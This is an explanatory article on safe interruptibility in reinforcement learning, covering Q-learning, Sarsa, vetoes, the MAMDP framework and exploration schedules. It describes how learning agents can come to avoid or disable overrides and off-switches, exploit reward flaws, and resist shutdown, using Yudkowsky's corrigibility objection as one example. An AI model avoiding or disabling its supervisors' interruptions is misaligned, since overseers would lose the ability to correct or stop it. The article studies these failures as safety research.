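# Does safe interruptibility hold when only specific actions are interrupted?

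## What safe interruptibility guarantees

Safe interruptibility is a property of some reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent has the property if, despite interruptions during learning, it eventually learns to act as if it would never be interrupted again. It therefore doesn't learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, formally defined the property and proved which of several learning algorithms have it.

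*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) argues that anyone can install a kill switch, and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The paper therefore calls the newspapers' description of safe interruptibility as "Google's big red button" misleading. The description also wrongly suggests that a supervisor must stop the whole run. A supervisor can instead override a single action, which means replacing the action the agent chose. For example, a safety driver may correct one turn of the wheel, or a filter may block one command and let the rest through. Whether the 2016 proofs hold for overrides of single actions depends on how the agent learns.

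### How the agents learn

At each step the agent is in some state $s$, such as a position in a warehouse. It takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and arrives in a next state $s'$. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of all future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 on every step for ever gives a return of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.

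Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state, and its action values are written $Q^*$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by picking the action with the largest $Q^*$ value in each state. A learning agent starts with a table of guesses and corrects one entry after each step. This correction, or backup, moves the entry for $(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value.

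Two classic algorithms do this almost identically. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

and Sarsa uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The only difference is the next action inside the brackets. Q-learning plugs in whichever action currently has the highest estimate in $s'$, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa plugs in the action that the agent really takes there. (The name spells out the data that the rule consumes: state, action, reward, state, action.)

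The difference between off-policy and on-policy learning matters because a learner must sometimes try actions that look inferior, or it would never find out that an estimate was wrong. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the optimal policy's values even from behaviour full of such experiments. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, experiments included. In ordinary training, both algorithms converge to $Q^*$ if the experiments become rarer, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often (a condition called coverage). But overrides do not become rarer, and a supervisor would not want them to.

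### A robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong begin with the example of a warehouse robot. It can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, because its designers consider that job more important. But it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a human then has to shut it down and carry it indoors, which gives it a reward of 0. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5. A robot that treats these interruptions as part of the task will learn that sorting is better and stay inside, even though its designers still consider carrying boxes more important.

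Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix the problem by deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the agent for what it loses when interrupted. In their 2016 paper, the two instead treat the interruption as a change to the agent's policy rather than as part of the environment. The supervisor leaves the agent's observations alone and temporarily replaces its policy with a different one, as though the agent had chosen to behave differently for a while. This helps because an executed action, meaning the action that takes effect, has the same consequences whoever chose it. For example, stepping back from a ledge leads to the same place and the same reward whether the robot's own policy or a human picked the step.

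### The definition

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption scheme with three parts. The trigger $I$ maps the history so far to a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when sensors show the robot at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the behaviour that replaces the agent's own, such as stepping away from the edge or freezing. The override probability $\theta_t$ is the chance that the override takes effect at time $t$ when the trigger returns 1.

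Orseau and Armstrong state explicitly that $\theta$ is the chance that a button press takes effect, not the chance that somebody presses the button. The designers build $\theta$ into the agent. It has to start below 1, because a supervisor who always overrode the agent in some state would keep it from ever trying the alternatives there, and it has to rise to 1 so that the button becomes reliable.

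In an MDP, where the trigger need only look at the current state, the agent's behaviour under this scheme is a mixture of two policies:

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

In states where the trigger is inactive, $I(s) = 0$ and the agent follows its own policy $\pi$. At the cliff edge, where $I(s) = 1$ and $\theta_t = 0.9$, the replacement policy takes control with probability 0.9.

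The definition of safe interruptibility then compares two things that are easy to run together: the mixture, which generates the agent's experience, and the agent's own policy $\pi$ with the overrides stripped away. Write $h_{<t}$ for the history that the mixture has produced before time $t$, $V^{\pi}(h_{<t})$ for the expected return of following $\pi$ from that point with no further overrides, and $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that

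$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\left[V^{\pi^*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

with probability 1, in every environment of the class under study. A weaker version asks only that the gap shrink to zero on average over time.

Safe interruptibility guarantees that if a supervisor permanently stops interrupting an agent after a very long period of learning, the agent will from then on do about as well as any agent could from the same state. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the aim as learning the dynamics of the environment without learning the pattern of interruptions.

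### What Orseau and Armstrong prove

If a policy is optimal when training ends, it passes this test trivially, because it remains optimal even when people override its actions. The test is harder for an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

Q-learning is still safely interruptible. The theorem requires a finite MDP in which every state is reachable from every other, bounded rewards, suitably decreasing learning rates, and enough exploration that every action is tried infinitely often in every state despite the interruptions. Under these conditions, the Q-table converges to the same $Q^*$ as it would without interruptions, because the Q-learning update doesn't depend on $\theta$ or on the action the agent takes next. An agent that increasingly chooses the action with the highest Q-value therefore becomes optimal.

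Sarsa is not safely interruptible. Its update uses the value of the next action actually taken, and near an active trigger the supervisor chooses that action. The learned values therefore converge to those of the agent's policy mixed with the supervisor's overrides.

Orseau and Armstrong show that this does harm, using an environment with two states and a discount of 0.5. In $s_1$, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and moves it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ gives 0. An interruption in $s_2$ forces the agent to take $b$.

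Without overrides the agent should always take $a$, which earns 1 per step and is worth 2. Staying in $s_1$ for ever is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. Now set $\theta$ to 0.5. An agent that keeps heading for $s_2$ collects its first reward of 1, but at the next step it gets 1 only half the time. Even if one generously grants it the full reward at every step after that, the total comes to

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

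and the true figure is lower, since later visits to $s_2$ bring further overrides. Staying put now wins. An agent that chooses the best policy available under supervision settles in $s_1$, never enters $s_2$, and so never meets an override again. From outside, its behaviour looks completely undisturbed. It nevertheless falls 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum at every step, for ever, which is why not even the weaker, averaged version of the definition lets it through.

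Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions in $s_2$. Suppose both start with the correct uninterrupted values, which in $s_2$ are 2 for action $a$ and 1 for action $b$ (no reward now, then half of 2). When the agent moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$, both algorithms update the entry for that move. Sarsa's target is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ if the agent then takes $a$, but $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ if an override forces $b$. With overrides half the time, the entry drifts towards 1.75, and then lower as the entries for $s_2$ themselves decline. As $\theta$ rises towards 1, which the definition requires, the upper limit on the value of moving to $s_2$ falls from 1.75 to 1.5, so Sarsa has even more reason to avoid $s_2$. Q-learning's target is 2 in both cases. Its estimate for $a$ in $s_1$ therefore stays at 2, against $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, and the agent keeps moving to $s_2$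 however often the supervisor overrides it there.

The interruption in this example forces one particular action in one particular state, and the agent keeps running. The original negative result is therefore already about a specific action. The positive result for Q-learning also applies to such cases, because the definition covers every trigger and every interruption policy, including a trigger that fires in a single state and a policy that always substitutes the same action.

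Sarsa needs only a small change to be safely interruptible. In the variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the backup samples its next action from the agent's own policy $\pi$ instead of using the action the supervisor imposed. As the agent explores less, the sampled action is almost always the one with the highest estimate, so the backup approaches Q-learning's and the table converges to $Q^*$ again. Orseau and Armstrong also show that one idealised, uncomputable agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, can have the weaker form of safe interruptibility.

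For these table-based learners, the next action used in the backup is a better guide to the results than whether the method is called off-policy or on-policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the popular explanation that on-policy methods like Sarsa are sensitive to the policy that produced their data, while off-policy methods like Q-learning are not. That is right about the two standard algorithms, but Safe Sarsa complicates it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the 2016 results to a model in which the executed action can depend on the agent's policy in any way. It counts essentially the same variant of Sarsa as on-policy and proves that this variant ends up where Q-learning does.

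### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees hold only in the limit. The definition does not bound how long an agent may spend avoiding its supervisor's interruptions before the bias fades, and a robot with a finite working life may never reach that point. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that relying on eventual optimality was unworkable for groups of agents that learn together, since such groups often have no guarantee of converging to anything optimal. Their alternative still requires coverage, and also requires that at each update the next table not depend on $\theta$, given the current table, the state and the executed action. Q-learning satisfies this condition. They point out, however, that overrides still push an agent towards some states and away from others, so some entries receive far more updates than others. Even if every individual update is correct, the table can be badly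 uneven halfway through training.

Safe interruptibility also only makes an agent indifferent to interruption, which is less than many people want from the word "interruptible". Leike and colleagues ask for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps that standard when it tests language models in the same environments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The 2016 guarantee does not provide this protection. An agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the interruption button places no value on the button. It will not go out of its way to disable the button, but it has no reason to avoid damaging it if the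 shortest route to its goal would do so.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was also a research associate, presented the paper as formalising one piece of corrigibility, an agent's broader disposition to help its operators correct or replace it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objected that interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about an agent that foresees being switched off and works out that it must keep running to reach its goal. He added that an agent that understood its own interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. His summary of the method is loose, since neither Q-learning nor Safe Sarsa treats the agent as having received the reward it expected, but his objection does not depend on that detail. Orseau and Armstrong had offered their idealised agent as a counterexample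 to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It is a counterexample under their assumptions, because the agent plans with models of the world outside it and never takes into account the overrides inside it. Yudkowsky has in mind an agent whose model of the world includes itself, which the theorem does not cover.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. They want to keep interventions from distorting a properly specified task, so it is useful that the agent learns nothing from being overruled. If supervisors intervene because the reward function is wrong, this property is a drawback. Q-learning will converge on the behaviour they keep overriding, and they will have to keep overriding it for as long as the agent runs.

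How the agent behaves around an interruption is a separate question. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions for later work. If an agent is shut down at two every morning, for example, it should ideally put its work in order beforehand rather than be indifferent to the shutdown. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between research on what a policy learns from interruptions in training and its own question of how an already trained drone flies once it regains control.

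For overrides of single actions, the most important restriction is that the trigger depends on the history up to the present step, before the agent chooses its action. The scheme can therefore force $b$ in a given state, but it cannot directly describe a supervisor who waits to see what the agent proposes and intervenes only if the proposal is $a$. This makes no difference in the two-state example, because with only two actions, blocking $a$ is the same as forcing $b$. If there were a third action, $c$, forcing $b$ would also block $c$, which a supervisor who objects only to $a$ would allow.

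## What it means to interrupt a single action

A supervisor can override an action on different grounds, and the grounds determine which proofs apply. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving car may take the wheel whenever the car is on an icy bridge, whatever it was about to do. The state alone then triggers the override. She may instead take the wheel on the bridge only if the car starts to overtake. This is a veto, an override triggered by the proposed action, which is the action the agent's policy selects before the supervisor intervenes. Or she may take the wheel on the bridge because the same driving program overtook on ice in a simulator that morning. The trigger is then the policy as a whole, including what it would do in other situations.

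### A task with one veto

These cases are easier to compare in a task small enough to work out by hand. The task's figures are illustrative calculations, not published results. Each episode, or run, begins in the start state and ends after one or two steps, so discounting is unnecessary.

| Place | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | 0 | the agent enters room $s$ |
| Start | R | 0.7 | the episode ends |
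| Start | D | −0.2 | the veto is off, and the agent enters an unsupervised copy of $s$ |
| Either room | X | 1 | the episode ends |
| Either room | Y | 0.6 | the episode ends |
| Either room | N | 0 | the episode ends |

In $s$, but not in the copy, a supervisor replaces X by N with probability $\theta$.

Without a veto, the best course is L then X, which brings 1, compared with 0.8 for D then X, 0.7 for R, and 0.6 for L then Y. A safely interruptible agent should therefore keep entering $s$ and proposing X, however often the supervisor steps in. If it learns to choose D or R because of the veto, it is avoiding supervision, because D disables the override and R keeps the agent out of the room where overrides happen. If it enters $s$ but proposes Y, it is adapting locally, since it still submits to supervision and picks an action the supervisor allows.

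### Writing the trigger as a rule

Langlois and Everitt describe all these overrides with a single model, the modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). It has the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, plus an action-selection function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The environment responds to the executed action as it would without a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the distribution over executed actions the empirical policy. If $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, nobody intervenes and the model is an ordinary MDP.

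For an override triggered by the state, $P_A$ is the mixture from the 2016 definition, in which the replacement policy acts with probability $\theta I(s)$ and the agent's own policy acts otherwise.

Suppose the supervisor of room $s$ worked this way and forced N with probability $\theta$ whatever the agent proposed. An agent that proposed Y would then lose its action as often as one that proposed X. Under the veto it would not:

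$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} (1-\theta)\,\pi(\text{X} \mid s) & \text{if } a = \text{X} \\ \pi(\text{Y} \mid s) & \text{if } a = \text{Y} \\ \pi(\text{N} \mid s) + \theta\,\pi(\text{X} \mid s) & \text{if } a = \text{N} \end{cases}$$

Only X loses probability, and all of it goes to N.

The mixture cannot reproduce this rule. Suppose some override strength $c = \theta I(s)$ and some replacement policy reproduced it for every policy the agent might have. An agent that always proposes Y always gets Y under the veto, so either $c$ is 0 or the replacement policy always picks Y. An agent that always proposes N always gets N, so either $c$ is 0 or the replacement policy always picks N. The replacement policy cannot always pick Y and also always pick N, so $c$ is 0, which means the mixture never blocks X.

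Orseau and Armstrong's more general definition lets the trigger and the replacement policy depend on the whole history, which leaves a loophole. A Q-learner's table follows from its starting values and its history, so a replacement policy could recompute the table, imitate the agent and swap every X for N. But someone would have to write that scheme for one particular learner, and the trigger would still depend only on what happened before the current proposal. El Mhamdi and colleagues, for example, treat the trigger's input as the state of a stop button, pushed or released, which carries no information about which action the agent is about to propose.

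A supervisor who rejects X must also choose what the agent does instead. Langlois and Everitt's example of a constraint removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which is equivalent to having the agent draw again until it proposes an allowed action. Suppose an agent proposes X 50% of the time, Y 30% and N 20%. If the supervisor always replaces X with N, the agent executes Y 30% of the time and N 70%. If the agent has to draw again, it executes Y 60% of the time and N 40%. The learner therefore gets different experience from the two methods, even though both block X. Redrawing is impossible if the agent always proposes X, because the other actions have zero probability and can't be rescaled.

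In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023), the supervisor intervenes even earlier, before the agent chooses an action. It removes actions from the agent's available set based on the history so far, so the agent never proposes an action that has to be rejected.

An override triggered by the whole policy needs the full generality of $P_A$. In a test environment that Langlois and Everitt built, an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both it can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and aborts the real attempt if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. For any action $a$ other than aborting, the rule is

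$$P_A(a \mid \pi, \text{Real}) = \bigl(1 - \pi(\text{Exploit} \mid \text{Sim})\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid \text{Real}),$$

and the remaining probability goes to aborting. If an agent would exploit the flaw in 30% of simulations, the supervisor aborts at least 30% of its real attempts, including some in which it would have done the work honestly. What matters is the agent's behaviour in a different state. Langlois and Everitt add that a MAMDP can also describe a supervisor who tries to interpret the internal activations of a neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied.

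In this model, the positive results no longer depend on the trigger. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning on any MAMDP converges to the $Q^*$ of the underlying MDP, provided the executed actions still cover every state and action. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learning theorem from state-triggered overrides to vetoes and policy inspection, and the corresponding result for Safe Sarsa extends in the same way. The 2016 definition lets $\theta$ rise towards 1 over time, but the MAMDP's rule has no time index, so a veto in this model has a fixed $\theta$.

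In room $s$, the agent proposes X without knowing whether the supervisor will veto it this time. Langlois and Everitt's diagram of the model can suggest that the agent does know before it decides, because it includes an arrow from the override rule to the policy. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, redraw the diagram so that each decision affects the next state only through a separate variable, the possibly overridden action, which the agent cannot observe when it chooses.

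The agent may still adapt to the veto over many episodes. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a policy is selected, which the policy can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it cannot. A veto that operates throughout training is of the first kind. If a supervisor first steps in after learning has stopped, the agent cannot learn from the intervention, so the question of safe interruptibility does not arise.

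The basic MAMDP also keeps no record of earlier overrides beyond what the state contains. Langlois and Everitt therefore had to add a cell to the grid when they adapted the off-switch task by Leike and colleagues. An interruption in that task lasts until the episode ends, and the added cell let the agent's position show whether it had already been interrupted. Conrad and colleagues instead let the override rule depend on the full history and allow the supervisor to have information that the agent lacks. For example, an on-board collision-avoidance system may detect an aircraft that is missing from the traffic data a drone's navigation policy receives. Two situations may then look identical to the policy, although the supervisor overrides it in only one of them. The proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent can see the state, so they do not automatically cover this extension.

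### Ending the whole episode

Overriding a single action is a simpler case for Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 theorem than stopping the run with a kill switch. In their scheme, a new random draw at each step determines whether the replacement policy acts. The agent keeps receiving states and rewards throughout, so every step allows an ordinary value update. If a supervisor ends the episode instead, the designers have to decide what value the learner should give to the point where it was cut off.

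Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can do better by preventing or causing it, unless it expects a return of exactly 0 from continuing. Which one helps depends on whether the expected return is positive or negative. For example, an agent that receives a penalty for every step may gain from ending early.

In the small task, suppose the supervisor drops the veto and instead shuts the agent down in half of the episodes in which it enters $s$, before it can act there. D disables this switch too. If shutdown has a value of zero, Q-learning's target for L is 0 in the interrupted episodes and 1 in the others, so the entry for L settles around 0.5. R is worth 0.7 and D 0.8, so the agent learns to give up some reward to disable the switch, even though Q-learning is safe according to the theorem. Taking the maximum over next actions does not help, because the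 backup for an interrupted episode contains no next action to maximise over.

Suppose instead that the learner treats the cut as an arbitrary stopping point and backs up the estimated value of $s$. The target for L is then 1, the value of the best action in $s$, whether or not the supervisor ends the episode. L keeps its value of 1, so the agent keeps entering the room.

Researchers worked out this distinction for a more mundane reason. They usually cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps, to save time and to vary the agent's experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target for a one-step backup as

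$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at time limits} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated value of the state the agent has just reached. Using such an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is known as bootstrapping.

One experiment compared two ways of handling a time limit in tabular Q-learning, with the set-up otherwise the same. The agent moved on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and each episode ended after three steps if the agent had not reached a goal. When the learner treated the time limit as a real ending, it always headed for the nearest goal, even with too few steps left to reach it. It always headed for the goal worth 50 when it bootstrapped at the time limit, which is the best policy for an agent with unlimited time.

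Pardo and colleagues say that the method is valid for any cause of early termination, which would include a supervisor's kill switch, though their experiments concern time limits. However, the estimate $\hat{v}(s')$ has to be reliable, which requires enough exploration. If the supervisor ended every episode as the agent entered $s$, the agent would never try X there, and its value for L would come from whatever number the table started with. The correction made at the interruption therefore needs experience from uninterrupted episodes.

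The distinction is now part of a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments. *Gymnasium* (2024) separates termination, which depends on the state reached and means that no further rewards are available, from truncation, where the agent could have continued. In its example of a race, the agent should optimise for the exact number of laps if the final signal is a termination, but has an incentive to act as if it would keep racing if the signal is a truncation. The latter is close to what safe interruptibility requires of an interrupted agent.

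A learning algorithm that receives both signals may still use them incorrectly. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits when training simulated walking robots, but adds that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. So even for a Q-learning agent, whether it learns to avoid shutdown may depend on how the code handles the last step.

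*Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers another remedy, switching off learning when somebody presses the button. It objects that this may amount to ending the trial, which limits the total reward, so the agent could still earn more reward by disabling the button to make trials longer. This objection is sound for a learner that compares the total rewards of whole trials, but it has less force against one-step Q-learning with the correct target at the interruption, because the update doesn't use the length of the trial. *Enter the Matrix* proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation in which it appears to keep acting and earning reward. Bootstrapping has a similar aim but needs no simulator, because it uses the learner's own estimate of the future.

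### Changing the world instead of the action

A human can also interfere without changing the agent's choice of action, such as by locking a door or lifting a robot off the floor. The agent still takes the action it chose, but the action has a different effect. Whatever the supervisor intended, the agent treats this effect as part of how its environment works, which Q-learning is designed to learn.

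In the small task, removing the reward for X can affect learning differently from vetoing X. With $\theta = 0.5$, suppose the supervisor lets the agent take X in $s$ but secretly removes its reward half the time. To an onlooker, this resembles the veto, because the agent proposes X, receives 0, and the episode ends. But the agent has executed X, so the entry for X in $s$ falls to 0.5. Y is now the best action in the room at 0.6, which makes L worth 0.6, against 0.7 for R and 0.8 for D, so Q-learning chooses D. Under the veto, a learner that records the action that took effect assigns the 0 to N. N is worth 0 anyway, and the entry for X stays at 1.

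In Orseau and Armstrong's rainy warehouse example, a human carries the robot inside, which changes the world rather than the robot's action. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, although it would cover a human taking over the robot's controls and driving it indoors.

The same issue arises in the off-switch task of Leike and colleagues, where an interruption forces the agent to stay in its cell until the episode ends, losing 1 point per step. They note that Orseau and Armstrong's solution instead replaces the agent's action. If the agent's "up" is still executed as "up" but doesn't move it, Q-learning will correctly learn that the cell is a bad place to be, which makes it worthwhile to detour to the button that disables the interruption.

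Designers can sometimes choose between the two descriptions. Langlois and Everitt note that if the learner observes the action before the supervisor modifies it, the modification becomes part of the transition dynamics and Q-learning takes account of it. This works only when the supervisor's rule depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state alone, as a veto does. It fails if the supervisor also considers the agent's behaviour in other states, because the same proposed action in the same state could then have different consequences depending on the rest of the policy.

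Conversely, a supervisor's physical intervention can be converted to an override only if it has the same effect and reward as an action the agent could have taken itself, because $P_A$ is a distribution over the agent's own actions. The veto in room $s$ meets this requirement because N is one of the agent's actions. Cutting the power to a robot's motors meets it only if the robot has an action for standing still and the training record contains that action instead of the one the robot proposed.

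## Why Q-learning can ignore a veto, and the trials this requires

Q-learning can learn the right values under a veto if the training record contains the executed action, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. The proof shows that the correct values don't depend on the override rule, and that Q-learning reaches them if every action takes effect often enough in every state. A veto makes that condition hard to meet because it is meant to keep an action from taking effect.

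### Why the override rule drops out

The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which holds for every state and action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_S(s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for executing $a$ in $s$, $P_S(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over next states. The right-hand side is Q-learning's target, averaged over rewards and next states.

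The supervisor's override rule $P_A$ does not appear in this equation, because $R$ and $P_S$ depend only on the state and the executed action, and the maximum covers every action in $s'$, including those the supervisor would block there. Langlois and Everitt conclude in Proposition 2 that a value table and a policy satisfy the equation on a MAMDP exactly when they are optimal for the underlying MDP. The proof takes one line, because the MAMDP and the MDP have identical equations, but Langlois and Everitt count the proposition among the paper's more significant results.

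The agent still has to find this solution. In Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning, the agent submits a policy at each step and then observes which action took effect. It updates that action's Q-value with a learning rate of $1/N(s,a)$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times $a$ has taken effect in $s$.

Suppose the largest error in the table is $e$. The reward in the update's target is correct on average. The rest of the target is a discounted maximum over estimates that are each wrong by at most $e$, so the maximum is also wrong by at most $e$, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma e$. Repeated updates average out the randomness in rewards and next states, bringing every entry's error down towards $\gamma e$. The same argument then applies with this smaller bound, so the errors keep shrinking towards zero.

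Q-learning on a MAMDP converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if coverage holds for the executed actions (Theorem 6 in the same paper). The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that later updates can correct any earlier error. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. Learning rates of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ meet both requirements, but if an action takes effect only five times, its rates add up to just 2.28.

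The override rule affects only which entry the learner updates at each step. It can slow or stop the learning of an entry, but it cannot change the value the updates converge to.

In the small task with $\theta = 0.9$, suppose the agent enters $s$ and proposes X. N takes effect nine times in ten, and the agent receives 0 and the learner updates the entry for N. X takes effect the other time, which brings the entry for X to 1. The agent occasionally tries Y, which brings the entry for Y to 0.6. The target for L is the largest of these entries, which is 1, whatever the supervisor does next. D is worth 0.8 and R is worth 0.7, so the agent keeps choosing L and proposing X.

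This earns the agent 0.1 per episode on average, far less than it could get by choosing D or R, or by proposing Y. But if the supervisor withdrew the veto, the agent would earn 1 from the next episode on, which is what safe interruptibility requires.

Langlois and Everitt saw the same persistence, again at a loss of reward, in the task where a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act in reality. Completing the real job earned 2, exploiting the flaw in the reward function earned 3, and an aborted attempt earned −3. Early in training, the Q-learning agent completed the real job and earned close to 2 per episode because of how the code broke ties between equal estimates. It then learned to attempt the exploit, the supervisor kept aborting its attempts, and its average reward fell to about −3. All 100 training runs ended with this policy.

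In another experiment, the more probability the policy gave to an action, the less likely the override rule was to execute it. Three actions earned rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning correctly learned to propose the first one every time, but the rule executed it only about 2% of the time, and the average reward was −0.46.

### How often the supervisor has to give way

Theorem 6 concerns executed actions, so it is not enough for the agent to propose every action. Many agents explore with an ε-greedy policy, which picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. Langlois and Everitt warn that such a policy might not fully explore a MAMDP, since a supervisor may replace some action every time the agent proposes it.

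In the simulation task, the supervisor came close to aborting every real attempt at the exploit. The agent explored with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and had three actions, so once it favoured the exploit, it proposed the exploit in simulation about 93% of the time. The supervisor therefore let about one real attempt in 15 go ahead, and only those attempts could teach the agent that the exploit earns 3 in reality. If the agent had stopped exploring in simulation, the supervisor would have aborted every real attempt.

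Orseau and Armstrong let exploration and the supervisor's failures fade together. On the $n$-th visit to a state, they set

$$\varepsilon_n = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta_n = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. With $m$ actions, the agent proposes each action with probability at least $\varepsilon_n/m$. An exploratory action takes effect if the override also fails, so its probability is at least $cc'/(mn)$. These probabilities add up to infinity over all visits. By a standard result called the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the action then takes effect infinitely often. If exploration and override failures both faded like $1/n$, their product would fall like $1/n^2$. That series has a finite sum, so the agent might try the action only a few times, or never.

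The same bound holds for a veto. In room $s$, the probability that X takes effect on visit $n$ is

$$(1-\theta_n)\,\pi_n(\text{X} \mid s) \;\ge\; \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{c}{m\sqrt{n}} = \frac{cc'}{mn}$$

Y and N take effect more often because the supervisor never blocks them. The supervisor also never overrides the agent in the start state, so ordinary exploration there is enough to bring it into $s$ infinitely often. The proof still holds when $\theta$ changes, because $\theta$ does not appear in Q-learning's target. The 2016 schedule therefore gives coverage under a veto too.

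How many executions does this involve? Take $c = c' = 1$ and three actions. If the agent currently prefers another action, it proposes X only as an experiment. X can then be expected to take effect

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right) \approx 3.3$$

times in the first 10,000 visits. Doubling that number would take about 180 million visits. If X is the preferred action, the agent proposes it almost every time, and about 190 proposals get through in 10,000 visits. By then $\theta$ has risen to 0.99, so the supervisor still gives way to one proposal in 100. By the millionth visit, X has taken effect about 2,000 times.

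Designers could choose a much smaller $c'$, such as 0.01. Then $\theta$ starts at 0.99, and even a preferred X takes effect only about twice in 10,000 visits. But an agent that starts out preferring another action would need about $10^{130}$ visits before it could expect to execute X once as an experiment. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but no robot would make that many visits.

Orseau and Armstrong also offer a schedule that uses the logarithm of elapsed time instead of $\sqrt{n}$. It allows far more exploration, but with $c' = 1$, $\theta$ reaches 0.99 only after about $10^{43}$ steps. They leave open whether $\theta$ could rise faster without losing convergence.

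Some shields, which are programs that check an agent's actions before they take effect, leave every action possible by design. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes actions less likely if their predicted cost exceeds the remaining safety budget, but doesn't rule them out. As with $\theta < 1$, the agent can still try every action, but a costly action sometimes takes effect.

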